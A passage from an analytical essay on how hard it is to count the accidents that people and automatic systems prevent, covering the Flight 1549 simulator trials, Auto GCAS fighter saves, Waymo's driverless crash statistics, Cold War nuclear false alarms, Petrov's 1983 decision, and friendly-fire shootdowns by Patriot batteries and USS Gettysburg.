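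That April, NTSB investigators had pilots try to reach an airport, using simulators at Airbus's training center in Toulouse. The simulators reproduced the weight, wind and flight path up to the loss of thrust. The pilots knew what was going to happen, and in 15 valid attempts they turned toward an airport at once. In another attempt, the pilot waited 35 seconds to allow for the time a real crew would need to understand the problem and decide what to do.

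| When the pilot turned | Runway | Attempts | Successful landings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | LaGuardia 13 | 7 | 5 |
| Immediately | LaGuardia 22 | 6 | 2 |
| Immediately | Teterboro 19 | 2 | 1 |
| After 35 seconds | LaGuardia 13 | 1 | 0 |

Without the delay, pilots landed safely in eight of 15 attempts, or 53%. With it, the only attempt failed, even though the pilot was aiming for the runway with the best results. Whether a safe landing looked possible therefore depended on whether the simulation included the delay.

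One attempt is little evidence by itself, because a crew with an even chance of landing after such a delay would fail a single try half the time. But the aircraft's glide performance also gives a reason to expect failure. According to the airline's checklist, an A320 without engines descends about 1,600 feet per minute at its best gliding speed and covers about 2.5 miles for every 1,000 feet of height it loses. In 35 seconds, it would therefore lose roughly 930 feet of height and more than two miles of range. Flight 1549 never got above about 3,060 feet, and it was flying away from LaGuardia.

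When the documents became public in May 2010, CBS News' *NTSB* ran the headline "Sully Could Have Made it Back to LaGuardia", though the article said the river had been the better choice. In a filing quoted by MPR News' *A final look at Flight 1549* (2010), Airbus called a return to runway 13 "technically feasible" but also supported the pilots' decision. The headline was true only of a pilot who knew in advance that the engines would fail. Boeing had made a similar assumption when it expected 737 MAX pilots to respond correctly to MCAS within three seconds.

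Even the attempts without a delay support Sullenberger's decision not to turn back, because almost half of them failed, and a failed return could have ended in a crash in a densely populated city. He told investigators that turning back would have been an "irrevocable choice", because if he had then found that he couldn't reach the runway, he would have had nowhere else to land.

The investigators also tested the water landing in the simulator. Airbus had certified the A320 for ditching on the assumption that it would touch the water at about half a degree below horizontal. In 12 valid attempts, only one pilot came in that shallow, an Airbus test pilot using a special technique. The other 11 touched down at between 1.5 and 3.6 degrees. Flight 1549 had come down at 3.4 degrees, much steeper than Airbus had assumed but within the range of the simulator attempts.

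## Accidents prevented by machines, and fleets without a supervising driver

Machines also correct people's mistakes, and most of those cases go unrecorded too. The US Air Force is a partial exception. Since 2014 it has counted the fighter jets that one automatic device has saved, and disputes over that count show how hard it is to confirm even a few such cases.

### A fighter that pulls itself up

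The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) guards against crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, perhaps after blacking out in a hard turn or losing track of which way is up. Lockheed Martin developed the system with the Air Force and NASA, and the company's description of it, *Auto GCAS*, attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

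On the F-16, the system uses the jet's position, its performance and a digital map of the terrain to predict whether the jet is about to hit the ground. If so, the system waits until the last moment, rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The pilot doesn't have to do anything, but can override it. The 2023 paper *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* points out that the system uses no machine learning and acts only after the point at which a pilot would normally have pulled up.

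The designers made the system intervene late because pilots ignore or switch off devices that interrupt them needlessly. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024), a study for the FAA on bringing the system to small civil aircraft, lists the system's principles as "Do No Harm", "Do Not Interfere" and "Prevent Collisions". Preventing collisions comes last because a system that flies a healthy aircraft into danger, or that pilots disable, is worse than none.

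Because Auto GCAS acts late, its saves are also easier to confirm. When it takes control, there is little time left for anything else to prevent the crash, whereas most takeovers by Waymo's safety drivers prevented nothing. The clearest cases are those where the pilot has blacked out. According to The Aviationist's *Automatic Terrain Awareness and Warning System Certified on USMC F/A-18s* (2025), pilots who lose consciousness in a hard turn are out for 12 seconds on average and need another 15 to recover. Lockheed Martin describes a student pilot whose F-16 began to pull up by itself while he was unconscious. He came to during the pull-up and pulled harder.

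### Three F-22s, or one

A save is harder to confirm when the pilot was awake. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet* describes three incidents on which the Air Force Safety Center and Lockheed Martin disagreed. All three involved the F-22, which has a simpler version of the system. The pilot sets a minimum altitude, and the system tries to keep the jet above it.

| Incident | What the system did | Lowest height | Air Force Safety Center | Lockheed Martin |
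|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016, Gulf of Mexico | Sounded an alert, and the pilot recovered | 1,430 ft above sea level | Save | Not confirmed |
| June 2020, Alaska | Took control | About 2,600 ft above ground | Save | Save |
| March 2021, Pacific | Took control | 1,730 ft above water | Save | Not confirmed |

After the system activates on an F-16, Lockheed Martin normally analyses the system's data. Too little of that data was available for the F-22s, so the company relied on a Defense Department office that had reviewed mishap reports and interviewed the pilots. Lockheed Martin therefore claims fewer saves than its customer does.

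The doubts about the 2016 incident seem reasonable. The Safety Center counted it because the disoriented pilot "likely would have flown below the 1,000 feet floor or impacted the water", but only hitting the water would have been an accident. The jet was at 1,540 feet and falling at 9,400 feet per minute, so it was about ten seconds from the water. After the alert sounded, the pilot stopped the descent within another 110 feet. The alert may have saved his life, but he might have looked at his instruments in those ten seconds anyway.

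The case is stronger for the 2021 incident. The jet was diving at 42 degrees and about 800 mph, so it was losing nearly 800 feet of height per second. Its lowest point was 1,730 feet above the ocean, so an equally hard pull-up started little more than two seconds later would have come too late. The pilot was looking for another aircraft. He may have been about to notice the dive, but he had very little time to do so.

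Published totals differ partly for this reason and partly because they date from different years. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, while Lockheed Martin's total is 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The latest dated count, from The Aviationist for 2022, is 12 F-16s and three F-22s. Because the F-22 has one seat, that makes 15 aircraft and 16 pilots, or 13 aircraft and 14 pilots if the Alaska incident is the only F-22 save counted.

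### Devices whose saves nobody counts

Few other devices have such a count. In many modern airliners, flight-envelope protection stops the pilot from commanding an angle or speed at which the aircraft would stall or break. In cars, electronic stability control brakes individual wheels when the car begins to skid. The driver may notice only a flickering light on the dashboard, and has no reason to tell anyone. Both devices make small, early corrections, which are hard to count for the same reason as an operator's routine adjustments.

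Some devices work with a person to prevent accidents. TCAS, a system on airliners, detects other aircraft, warns the pilot and recommends a maneuver (*Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, 2026). If the pilot follows the advice and the aircraft miss each other, both the pilot and TCAS helped prevent the collision.

A device that acts rarely and conspicuously is easier to track. Garmin's Autoland can land a small aircraft when the pilot is incapacitated. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports one recorded activation outside testing. The number of activations is therefore known, but one is too few to show how well the system works.

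Automatic devices can also cause accidents, and a list of the accidents they prevent leaves these out. MCAS, an automatic correction system, brought down two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft. Nobody has a count of the flights on which it activated for good reason.

### Comparing accident rates instead

Researchers can compare accident rates with and without a device instead of judging whether it prevented a particular accident. This comparison captures both the accidents the device prevents and those it causes, even if nobody noticed either. But the two groups usually differ in other ways.

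Automatic emergency braking, which brakes when a driver fails to react to an obstacle ahead, is one of the best-measured examples. In *Effectiveness of Forward Collision Warning and Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems* (2017), Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, used police-reported crashes from 22 US states. She compared cars whose buyers had chosen the optional system with cars of the same models without it. Cars with both a collision warning and automatic braking ran into the vehicle in front 50% less often, but other vehicles ran into them from behind 20% more often.

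A count of saves would have missed that increase in cars being hit from behind. Suppose cars without the system hit the vehicle in front 100 times and are hit from behind 100 times. With the system, those numbers would be 50 and 120, so the total would fall by 15%, from 200 to 170. The benefit should grow as more of the cars behind get the system too.

The main confounder is that people who pay extra for a safety option may already be more careful drivers, which would make the device look more effective than it is. They may also rely on it and become less attentive, though that is an effect of the device and belongs in the result. Cicchino adjusted for other influences on crash risk, but no adjustment can fully replace assigning the device at random.

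Newer cars are a rougher test because they combine many improvements. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an insurance study of 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's cars. Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general, and 86% and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest cars with modern driver assistance. Drivers of the latest cars therefore had roughly 14% fewer property-damage claims (0.12 / 0.14 = 0.86) and 20% fewer injury claims than drivers in general. Driver assistance probably accounts for part of that difference, but better brakes and the kind of people who buy new cars may also contribute.

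LeClair and colleagues write that Auto GCAS significantly reduced ground collisions on fighters, but they don't give rates. AFRL expects it to prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from flying into the ground, or about 74% of all F-16 deaths. The Marine Corps planned to put a similar system on its older F/A-18 Hornets from early 2026, and according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*, the Navy will begin installing Auto GCAS on newer models. While only some of the jets have it, analysts can compare them with the rest over the same months, which may provide a better test of its effect.

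### Taking the driver out

The same comparison works for a human. When nobody on board can take over, no driver can hide the software's faults, and any fault that ends in a crash shows up in the crash rate. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those expected of human drivers over the same distance:

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
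|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

For crashes with any injury, that is about 180 instead of about 1,020. The counts include crashes that were other people's fault.

The human benchmark comes from police crash records and estimates of miles traveled in the counties where Waymo operates. It covers passenger vehicles on the kinds of road that Waymo uses, excluding freeways. Waymo's researchers then give more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes. They also raise the injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police.

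Without that last correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and the reduction would still be 74%. The airbag comparison has no such correction and also shows an 82% reduction.

Where the cars drive matters more. The benchmark for injury crashes is 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, whereas Waymo's rate is similar in both cities, at 0.56 and 0.67. The reduction is 71% in Phoenix and 90% in San Francisco. If the benchmark for San Francisco is too high, it will inflate the overall result. The benchmark also does not adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

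Empty cars also confound comparisons between driverless and human-driven cars. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), an analysis of federal crash reports from all operators, found that 52% of the driverless cars in crashes had nobody inside. In the sample used to compare severity, someone was hurt in 44% of crashes when the driverless car had an occupant and in 14% when it was empty, compared with 66% for human drivers. Empty cars explain about 42% of the gap in severity between driverless and human-driven cars. Carrying nobody has the real benefit of preventing injuries, but it isn't better driving. Airbag deployments are probably a fairer measure because they depend less on who is inside.

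Much of the evidence comes from Waymo or its partners, and Quartz reports that critics have asked for more independent evaluations. Jang cites one, a 2026 study by IIHS researchers that found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than for human drivers in the same areas and years. That reduction is smaller than 82%, but the study covers a different set of crashes, including many in which nobody was hurt.

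The crash types also suggest that the reduction is real. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected from the benchmark. The reduction was smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 instead of 169. Jang's data help explain why. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle struck them, while human drivers struck and were struck equally often. Abrupt braking by the driverless cars could account for some of this difference, though Jang found no sign of it.

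These results answer the question from the two-world example for one fleet in the places where it drives. The software has fewer crashes there without a supervising driver than human drivers have. But Waymo removed the supervising drivers only after years of finding and fixing faults with their help, and it chose which streets to start on. The results don't show what would have happened if it had removed them in 2015.

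A fleet can be much safer than the average motorist and still have crashes that a trained supervisor would prevent. In 2019, Waymo's safety drivers prevented 59% of the contacts that would otherwise have happened while they were supervising. Waymo would have to run supervised and driverless cars on the same routes to find out how many crashes supervisors would prevent in its driverless fleet.

Deaths are harder to assess. Waymo has driven more than the 255 million miles that Koopman's calculation requires of a fleet with no deaths. But its serious-injury category includes deaths, and the published figures imply about three crashes in that category. Waymo has also changed its software during those miles, which the calculation doesn't allow for.

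### Remote staff and freeways

Waymo still has remote staff who can respond when a car requests help with a confusing situation, although the company says the software keeps control of the driving. If a remote worker keeps a car out of a flooded street, nothing appears in the crash data. The crash rate therefore measures the software and the remote staff together. The staff probably can't prevent many sudden collisions, because requesting and receiving help takes too long, but they may help cars avoid dangers that develop slowly.

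Companies also report remote staff differently. Jang found that in the federal files Waymo lists no operator for its driverless cars, whereas Cruise, a former competitor, listed a remote one. If only crashes listed with no operator count as driverless, there were 456 from 2021 to 2024, all but one of them Waymo's. Including crashes listed with a remote operator raises the total to 576. Jang notes that a remote operator who is steering the car is arguably a human driver.

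Police officers and road workers can also stop a driverless car from getting into trouble. Fortune's November 2026 article *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* reports that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there had been no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but continued its service on city streets.

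None of these incidents counts against Waymo in the comparison with human drivers, because nobody crashed and the benchmark excludes freeways. They may have been harmless, or workers and officers may have prevented an accident by reacting in time. Either way, a low crash rate on city streets doesn't show that the cars are ready for freeways. The state acted without waiting for a crash.

### Two military claims from 2026

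In May 2026 Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of Air Force Special Operations Command, told a Senate committee about an AI tool that his staff had used since the first day of the war with Iran. *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026) reports that the tool converts top-secret intelligence about threats to a lower classification and sends it to cockpits and drone control stations. This takes two or three seconds, down from the 20 to 30 minutes that people needed. Conley said the command had data indicating that the tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" in 60 days.

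The claim is plausible, since a warning about a missile battery is more useful before the aircraft reaches it. But Conley gave no number and did not describe the data. If the data show only that crews changed course after a warning, they count interventions. To work out how many aircraft the warnings saved, the command would have to estimate how many would otherwise have come within range, drawn fire and been hit. The tool arrived on the first day of the war, so the command cannot compare losses in this war before and after its arrival. It could compare aircraft that received the warnings with similar ones that did not.

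By contrast, the losses are known exactly. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine 'Concerning' Rise in Incidents* (2026) counted 14 Air Force aircraft destroyed in 2026 by late May, already more than the decade's yearly average. That number doesn't refute Conley, because losses might have been higher without the tool. Crews who acted on the tool's warnings would also deserve part of the credit for any accidents prevented.

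Two months later Frank Kendall, Secretary of the Air Force from 2021 to 2025, said at an event tied to his book *Lethal Autonomy* that once AI is better than a person at deciding whom to kill, the military should "let the AI do it". According to Military Times' *Let the AI do it* (2026), he argued that machines don't get tired or afraid, and said he could easily imagine one being perfect at deciding whether to shoot at pop-up targets on a rifle range. He also described a flight in an F-16 under AI control. He thought the AI flew as well as the experienced pilot in the other aircraft. Each time the jet reached the lowest permitted altitude during a mock fight, the AI climbed and resumed the maneuver.

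The rifle range is hypothetical, and the flight is one demonstration of flying skill. The flight is fair evidence that the AI could perform that maneuver, and Kendall limited his claim accordingly ("at this at least"). It did not test decisions about whom to kill, and it provides little evidence about rare failures. Even 30 successful recoveries in a row would show only, with 95% confidence, that the AI fails less than about one time in ten.

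Kendall's point about tired and frightened operators has better support in the record of Auto GCAS, which includes pilots who blacked out or lost their bearings, conditions that don't affect the machine. But Auto GCAS has one narrow task and leaves the rest of the flying to the pilot. Kendall also set the condition that the military must first be confident the machine is better. He suggested using intensive simulation to monitor operators and check whether their interventions are necessary, which would produce the evidence his own examples lack.

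### Whose record the missing saves improve

The safety record of a person or machine looks better when someone or something else prevented their accidents and the record leaves those prevented accidents out. Knowing who or what prevented the accidents therefore gives a rough idea of which side the missing data would favor.

When a machine's safety record comes from supervised operation, counting the accidents that its supervisors prevented makes them look more useful and the machine less safe. For example, the accident record of Google's early test cars left out the collisions that, according to simulations, the drivers had prevented.

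Automatic protection also keeps accidents out of people's records, and counting those accidents would favor the machine. An F-16 pilot whom Auto GCAS pulled out of a dive has no crash on record, and neither does a driver whose car braked for a pedestrian he hadn't seen. Waymo's human benchmark includes many cars with automatic braking, so it compares Waymo with drivers who have some help from machines. Drivers without that help would probably do worse.

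Neither can be said when people and machines protect each other and only the joint result is recorded. This is true of Tesla's supervised robotaxis and most airliners. Airline crews manage malfunctions, while envelope protection and collision warnings guard against the crews' mistakes. An airline could start by searching its flight recordings for every activation of those devices and examining each one, as the Air Force does with Auto GCAS. That would give an estimate of how many accidents the devices prevented, but not how many the pilots prevented.

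## Military false alarms and friendly fire

An airline can search its own recordings for accidents that its crews and devices prevented. When operators watch for nuclear missiles or defend a warship, the government may keep the records secret for decades, and some kinds of fault were never recorded. The best public count of false alarms comes from the United States, where Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated the missile warning system after two false alarms in June 1980. They wrote a classified report and a public version.

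### 3,703 conferences

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes a system with two kinds of sensor. Satellites detected the heat of a rocket motor shortly after launch, and ground radars were supposed to pick up the missile itself some minutes later. All the data went to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, which sent its analysis to three other command posts: one at the Pentagon, a backup in Maryland, and one at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers. These three posts also received some data directly from the satellites and from the radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles.

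When the data was ambiguous, the four posts held a formal conference, which could take place at three levels.

| Conference | Who took part, and why | January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | Duty officers checked a sensor reading that was not a threatening launch, or a change to a sensor | 3,703 |
| Missile display, possible threat | Duty officers evaluated a detection that might threaten North America | 147 |
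| Threat assessment | Senior officers joined, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and forces took first steps to survive an attack | 4 |
| Missile attack | All senior personnel joined, including the president | 0 |

According to a White House table, a threat assessment conference immediately became a missile attack conference, the last step, if NORAD's assessment was "medium or high". The National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University that collects declassified documents, published the table.

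The count of 3,703 routine conferences overstates how many accidents the duty officers prevented. Some conferences involved no alarm, because officers also held one whenever someone moved or reconfigured a sensor in a way that might produce unusual readings. The others concerned real heat sources in the atmosphere or on the ground, which the satellites detected because the military had made them sensitive enough not to miss a launch. If the duty officers had misjudged such a reading, the radars would also have had to falsely indicate an attack, and NORAD's commander, the senior officers and the president would have had to make the same mistake, before anyone launched a missile. Like the first layer in the three-layer example, the duty officers stopped many alarms that a later check would have stopped too.

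The number of conferences also changes for reasons that have little to do with danger. Officers held about four routine conferences a day in 1979 and about 12 a day in the first half of 1980, but that increase does not mean they were preventing three times as many wars.

The duty officers' work could still have been very valuable. Suppose that, without them, one display conference in a million would have led to an accidental nuclear war. They would then have prevented an expected 0.004 wars in these 18 months, so almost certainly none. But at that rate, there would be an accidental nuclear war about once every 390 years without them.

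The table leaves out the faults that matter most for comparing people with machines, which are false warnings that a computer or communications device generated when no sensor had detected anything. According to Hart and Goldwater, this happened "with some frequency", but nobody had kept records of it before June 1980. NORAD's spokesmen thought it might happen two or three times a year. That estimate can't be checked, even through declassification, because the records were never kept.

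On 28 May 1980, SAC's display wrongly showed 2,020 incoming missiles for about six seconds, and the backup post's display briefly showed 9,000. Nobody called a conference, though NORAD began a technical investigation. The public did not learn of the event until 2012.

### The simulated attack of November 1979

The most alarming of the four threat assessment conferences took place on 9 November 1979. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), NORAD had been testing software that simulated a Soviet missile attack, and the simulated attack appeared on live warning displays at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president on board. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

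Robert Gates, a White House staff member who later ran the CIA, describes a false alarm of a Soviet missile attack in his memoir. William Odom, the military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, woke Brzezinski at three in the morning and told him that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. In a second call, Odom said 2,200. Brzezinski was one minute from telephoning Carter when Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

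This is hard to reconcile with what NORAD's officers told Hart when he visited. They said that almost from the start they had seen "a very high probability" that the warning was false. If so, it is odd that anyone let Brzezinski believe in an all-out attack for so long. Gates was repeating Brzezinski's story years later, and NORAD had a reason to show itself in control. If NORAD's version is right, the third phone call was the expected end of a routine check rather than the narrow escape the memoir suggests.

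NORAD had already asked for a separate computer for such tests, but the request was refused for lack of money. After the alarms of June 1980, the government funded a separate test facility, which began operating that September.

The other two conferences before June 1980 began with real objects. On 3 October 1979 a radar in Oregon detected an old rocket body falling out of orbit and reported it as a submarine-launched missile. Odom received that call at four in the morning and told Brzezinski that it was "chilling" and made him wonder how to use the four or five minutes left, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). On 15 March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four missiles from near the Kuril Islands to train its troops. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, calls launches from there "not unusual",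 but the area one of them might have reached included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

### The bomber crews who started their engines

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC's staff telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. SAC's duty controller ordered the crews of all bombers and tankers on alert to board their aircraft and start the engines, so that they could escape if missiles were really coming.

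The display soon cleared, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed on board. Then SAC's display showed land-based missiles, and later the Pentagon's showed submarine-launched ones. The Pentagon's duty officer called a display conference and then a threat assessment conference. Hart and Goldwater say the second conference was meant to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But such a conference also set off precautions, so the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack.

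The cause was a faulty chip that cost 46 cents. To check its lines, NORAD constantly sent the other posts a message in the format of a real attack report, with zeros for the numbers of missiles. The chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos.

On 6 June NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false warnings returned. SAC's crews started their engines again. Odom's memo from that day, the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), records that the alarm did not escalate to a threat assessment conference. GAO's *NORAD’s Missile Warning System* (1981), an audit for Congress, lists such a conference for 6 June, which would bring the total to five instead of four. The memo is probably right, since Odom wrote it within hours and Hart and Goldwater agree with him. Still, official sources disagree even about the few most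 serious alarms.

Hart and Goldwater credit people with stopping the false alarm, writing that the electronics produced wrong information and "the human part correctly evaluated it". The officers had three good reasons to disbelieve the alarm: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different command posts saw different numbers. But they could check the alarm against the sensors only because the satellites and radars were working properly and the system was designed to send their data to the posts by a separate route, so the designers deserve credit too.

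The officers may have prevented a needless take-off of the bomber force, which would have carried its own risks. They are very unlikely to have prevented a war, because starting a bomber's engines does not send it to attack, and Hart and Goldwater stress that civilian and military leaders would have had to take many more steps first.

But Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, argues that the outcome could have been worse if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same time, or if relations had been tenser. If the chip had failed in March 1980, while the four training missiles were in the air, the officers could not have said that the sensors had detected nothing.

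The officers did not act quickly on their conclusion, and they still had to work through procedures written for an attack. All the command posts decided within minutes that the data was wrong, yet the Pentagon's duty officer raised the conference to the second level about 24 minutes after the first false reading. On 6 June, SAC kept its alert going for 13 minutes after the conference had ended.

Hart and Goldwater also raise the opposite worry, that the controllers might not have coped with a real attack that began with a burst of meaningless data. The record of false alarms does not show whether they could have. No attack came, so even an officer who dismissed every warning without looking at it would have been right every time.

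Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter to expect another false alert someday, but assured him that "human safeguards" would prevent any irreversible action. The officers' performance in June 1980 supports that assurance for a fault that produced obvious nonsense, but a fault that showed a plausible attack would be a harder test.

### Petrov's decision

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the control center for the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites when the computers reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, that the ground radars had not confirmed the launches, and that he did not fully trust the new satellite system. Investigators concluded that the satellites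 had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket flames.

The Soviet Union kept the incident secret. By Petrov's account, his superiors reprimanded him for failing to fill in the duty log during the alarm. The incident became public in the 1990s, after the Soviet collapse, when Yuri Votintsev, a retired general who had commanded the Soviet missile defense forces, described it in his memoirs. Journalists then sought out Petrov. The date is not entirely settled, because a semi-official Russian history puts the incident in July 1983.

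Popular accounts credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015), for example, reports that "only a doubting overnight officer" stopped the Soviets from launching their missiles in retaliation.

Pavel Podvig, who studies Russia's nuclear forces, accepts Petrov's account and praises his decision, but doubts that it averted a war. His first reason is that Petrov did not decide how to respond to the alarm. The computer sent it up the chain of command automatically, and at least three higher command centers, those of the early-warning army, the Air Defense Forces and the General Staff, would have assessed it. Podvig is certain that one of them would have recognised the alarm as false.

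The second part concerns Soviet launch policy. According to Podvig, the Soviet Union planned to absorb a first strike and then retaliate with whatever survived, whereas the popular reading assumes it would fire as soon as its warning system reported an attack. In the 1980s it was also preparing to launch while an attack was under way, but that option too required nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Even if every layer had believed the satellites, the leadership would at most have issued a preliminary command that made a later launch possible. No missiles would have been launched, because the alarm was false and no explosions would have followed.

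The second part is stronger. The higher layers were not independent of Petrov, since he ran the satellite center and his superiors would have had less reason to doubt the alarm if he had confirmed it. They also worked in a tense year. A formerly secret US report, covered by The World, concluded that American actions may have put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". But a policy of waiting for explosions, if the leaders kept to it, would have protected against a mistake that all the layers shared.

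Podvig concedes that we don't know what would have happened if Petrov had kept silent or confirmed the alarm, and adds that Petrov didn't know either. His call was certainly an intervention, and a good decision on the evidence he had. Whether it prevented a nuclear war depends on how a small group of Soviet leaders would have behaved in a situation they never faced. The chance that war would have followed without his call was probably low, but even a low chance of preventing a nuclear war makes the decision extremely valuable.

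### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

An air defense crew has far less time, and there may be nobody above it who can stop a mistake. *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026) recounts how two British Tornado jets were returning to their base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, when an American Patriot missile battery shot one down, killing both men on board.

A British board of inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The battery lacked some of its communications equipment, so the crew had an incomplete picture of nearby aircraft, and the Tornado's identification signal was probably not working. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed. Holding fire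 briefly would therefore have prevented the accident, although the crew might never have known that.

On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misidentified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot. Between this shootdown and the previous one, an American F-16 pilot fired at a radar that had locked on to him and hit a Patriot battery, but nobody was hurt. He may have prevented another mistaken shootdown, or the battery may not have fired anyway.

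A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted that with about 60 Patriot units in the field and 41,000 coalition flights, the batteries had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error could lead to a shootdown. But, as with Worlds A and B, we can't tell from the two fatal shootdowns whether the computers misclassified only a few friendly aircraft or hundreds that the crews then left alone. The inquiries did not count how often a crew saw a false track and held fire.

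The crews may not have been well prepared to catch such errors. The board found that their training had focused on recognising generic threats and too little on identifying false alarms. Shukla quotes a Patriot platoon leader who said much the same about practice battles with too many things going on at once: "all it trains you to do is just react". Crews trained this way will tend to accept the computer's classification when they have a minute to decide.

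### USS Gettysburg

Early on 22 December 2024, local time, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two American F/A-18 Super Hornets over the Red Sea within about a minute. Its crew had mistaken the jets, which were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman, for anti-ship missiles fired by the Houthi movement in Yemen. The two men in the first jet ejected before the missile hit, and both survived. The second missile missed the other jet by one to two plane lengths.

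The public learned of these events in stages. Fortune (2024) reported that the first military statement mentioned one jet and said it had just taken off from the carrier, but the jet was returning. According to The Maritime Executive, the near miss became public when a source told Fox News that a second missile had passed within about 100 feet of another jet. In January 2025 the Navy's vice chief, Admiral Jim Kilby, told a conference that the cruiser had fired on "F/A-18s", and Breaking Defense (2025) noted the plural. The investigation, which the Navy published that December, revealed that the ship had also targeted a third friendly aircraft but not fired at it. The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), mentions the loss and the near miss but omits the third aircraft.

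It is unclear whether anyone's action saved the second jet. The pilot switched on his afterburners to get away, and the missile kept correcting its course toward him until its motor burned out. His acceleration may have saved the jet, or the missile might have missed anyway. The Maritime Executive reported that the Navy was also looking into whether someone had shut off the missile's guidance. If someone did, an operator on the ship that fired the missile may have saved the jet.

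*Equipment and people*

The equipment failed in several ways that night. The cruiser's Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) system, which queries an aircraft's transponder, had been faulty for weeks. Link 16, the network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions, went down from about 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m. on the investigation's clock, some two hours before the missiles were fired, according to Air Force Times. A radar aircraft overhead also had trouble with its radar. The cruiser had reduced its own radar coverage until shortly before it fired because its helicopter was landing, a normal precaution that made the returning jets harder to follow.

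People made the consequences of these faults worse. The sailors on watch did not know the IFF system was not working, because nobody had properly reported the fault, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The cruiser had not helped plan that night's strikes on Yemen and had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group. Its crew believed all friendly aircraft had landed. After the first launch someone radioed "Stop shooting at us", but for almost five minutes the strike group's battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire.

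The investigators put most of the blame on the cruiser's captain and called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that they also found that sailors across the group had enough information and time to prevent the incident. The finding about the decision is reasonable, but the equipment mattered too. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that no mechanical failures contributed, yet lists the IFF fault among the causes of the misidentification. According to TWZ, a Navy officer said that the IFF problem affected ships "across the board", and the Navy has spent over $55 million since the incident on correcting the combat system. Another captain might have asked more questions about what the same screens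 showed, but a working IFF system might have made those questions unnecessary. A tally that allowed one cause per accident would probably record the captain's decision.

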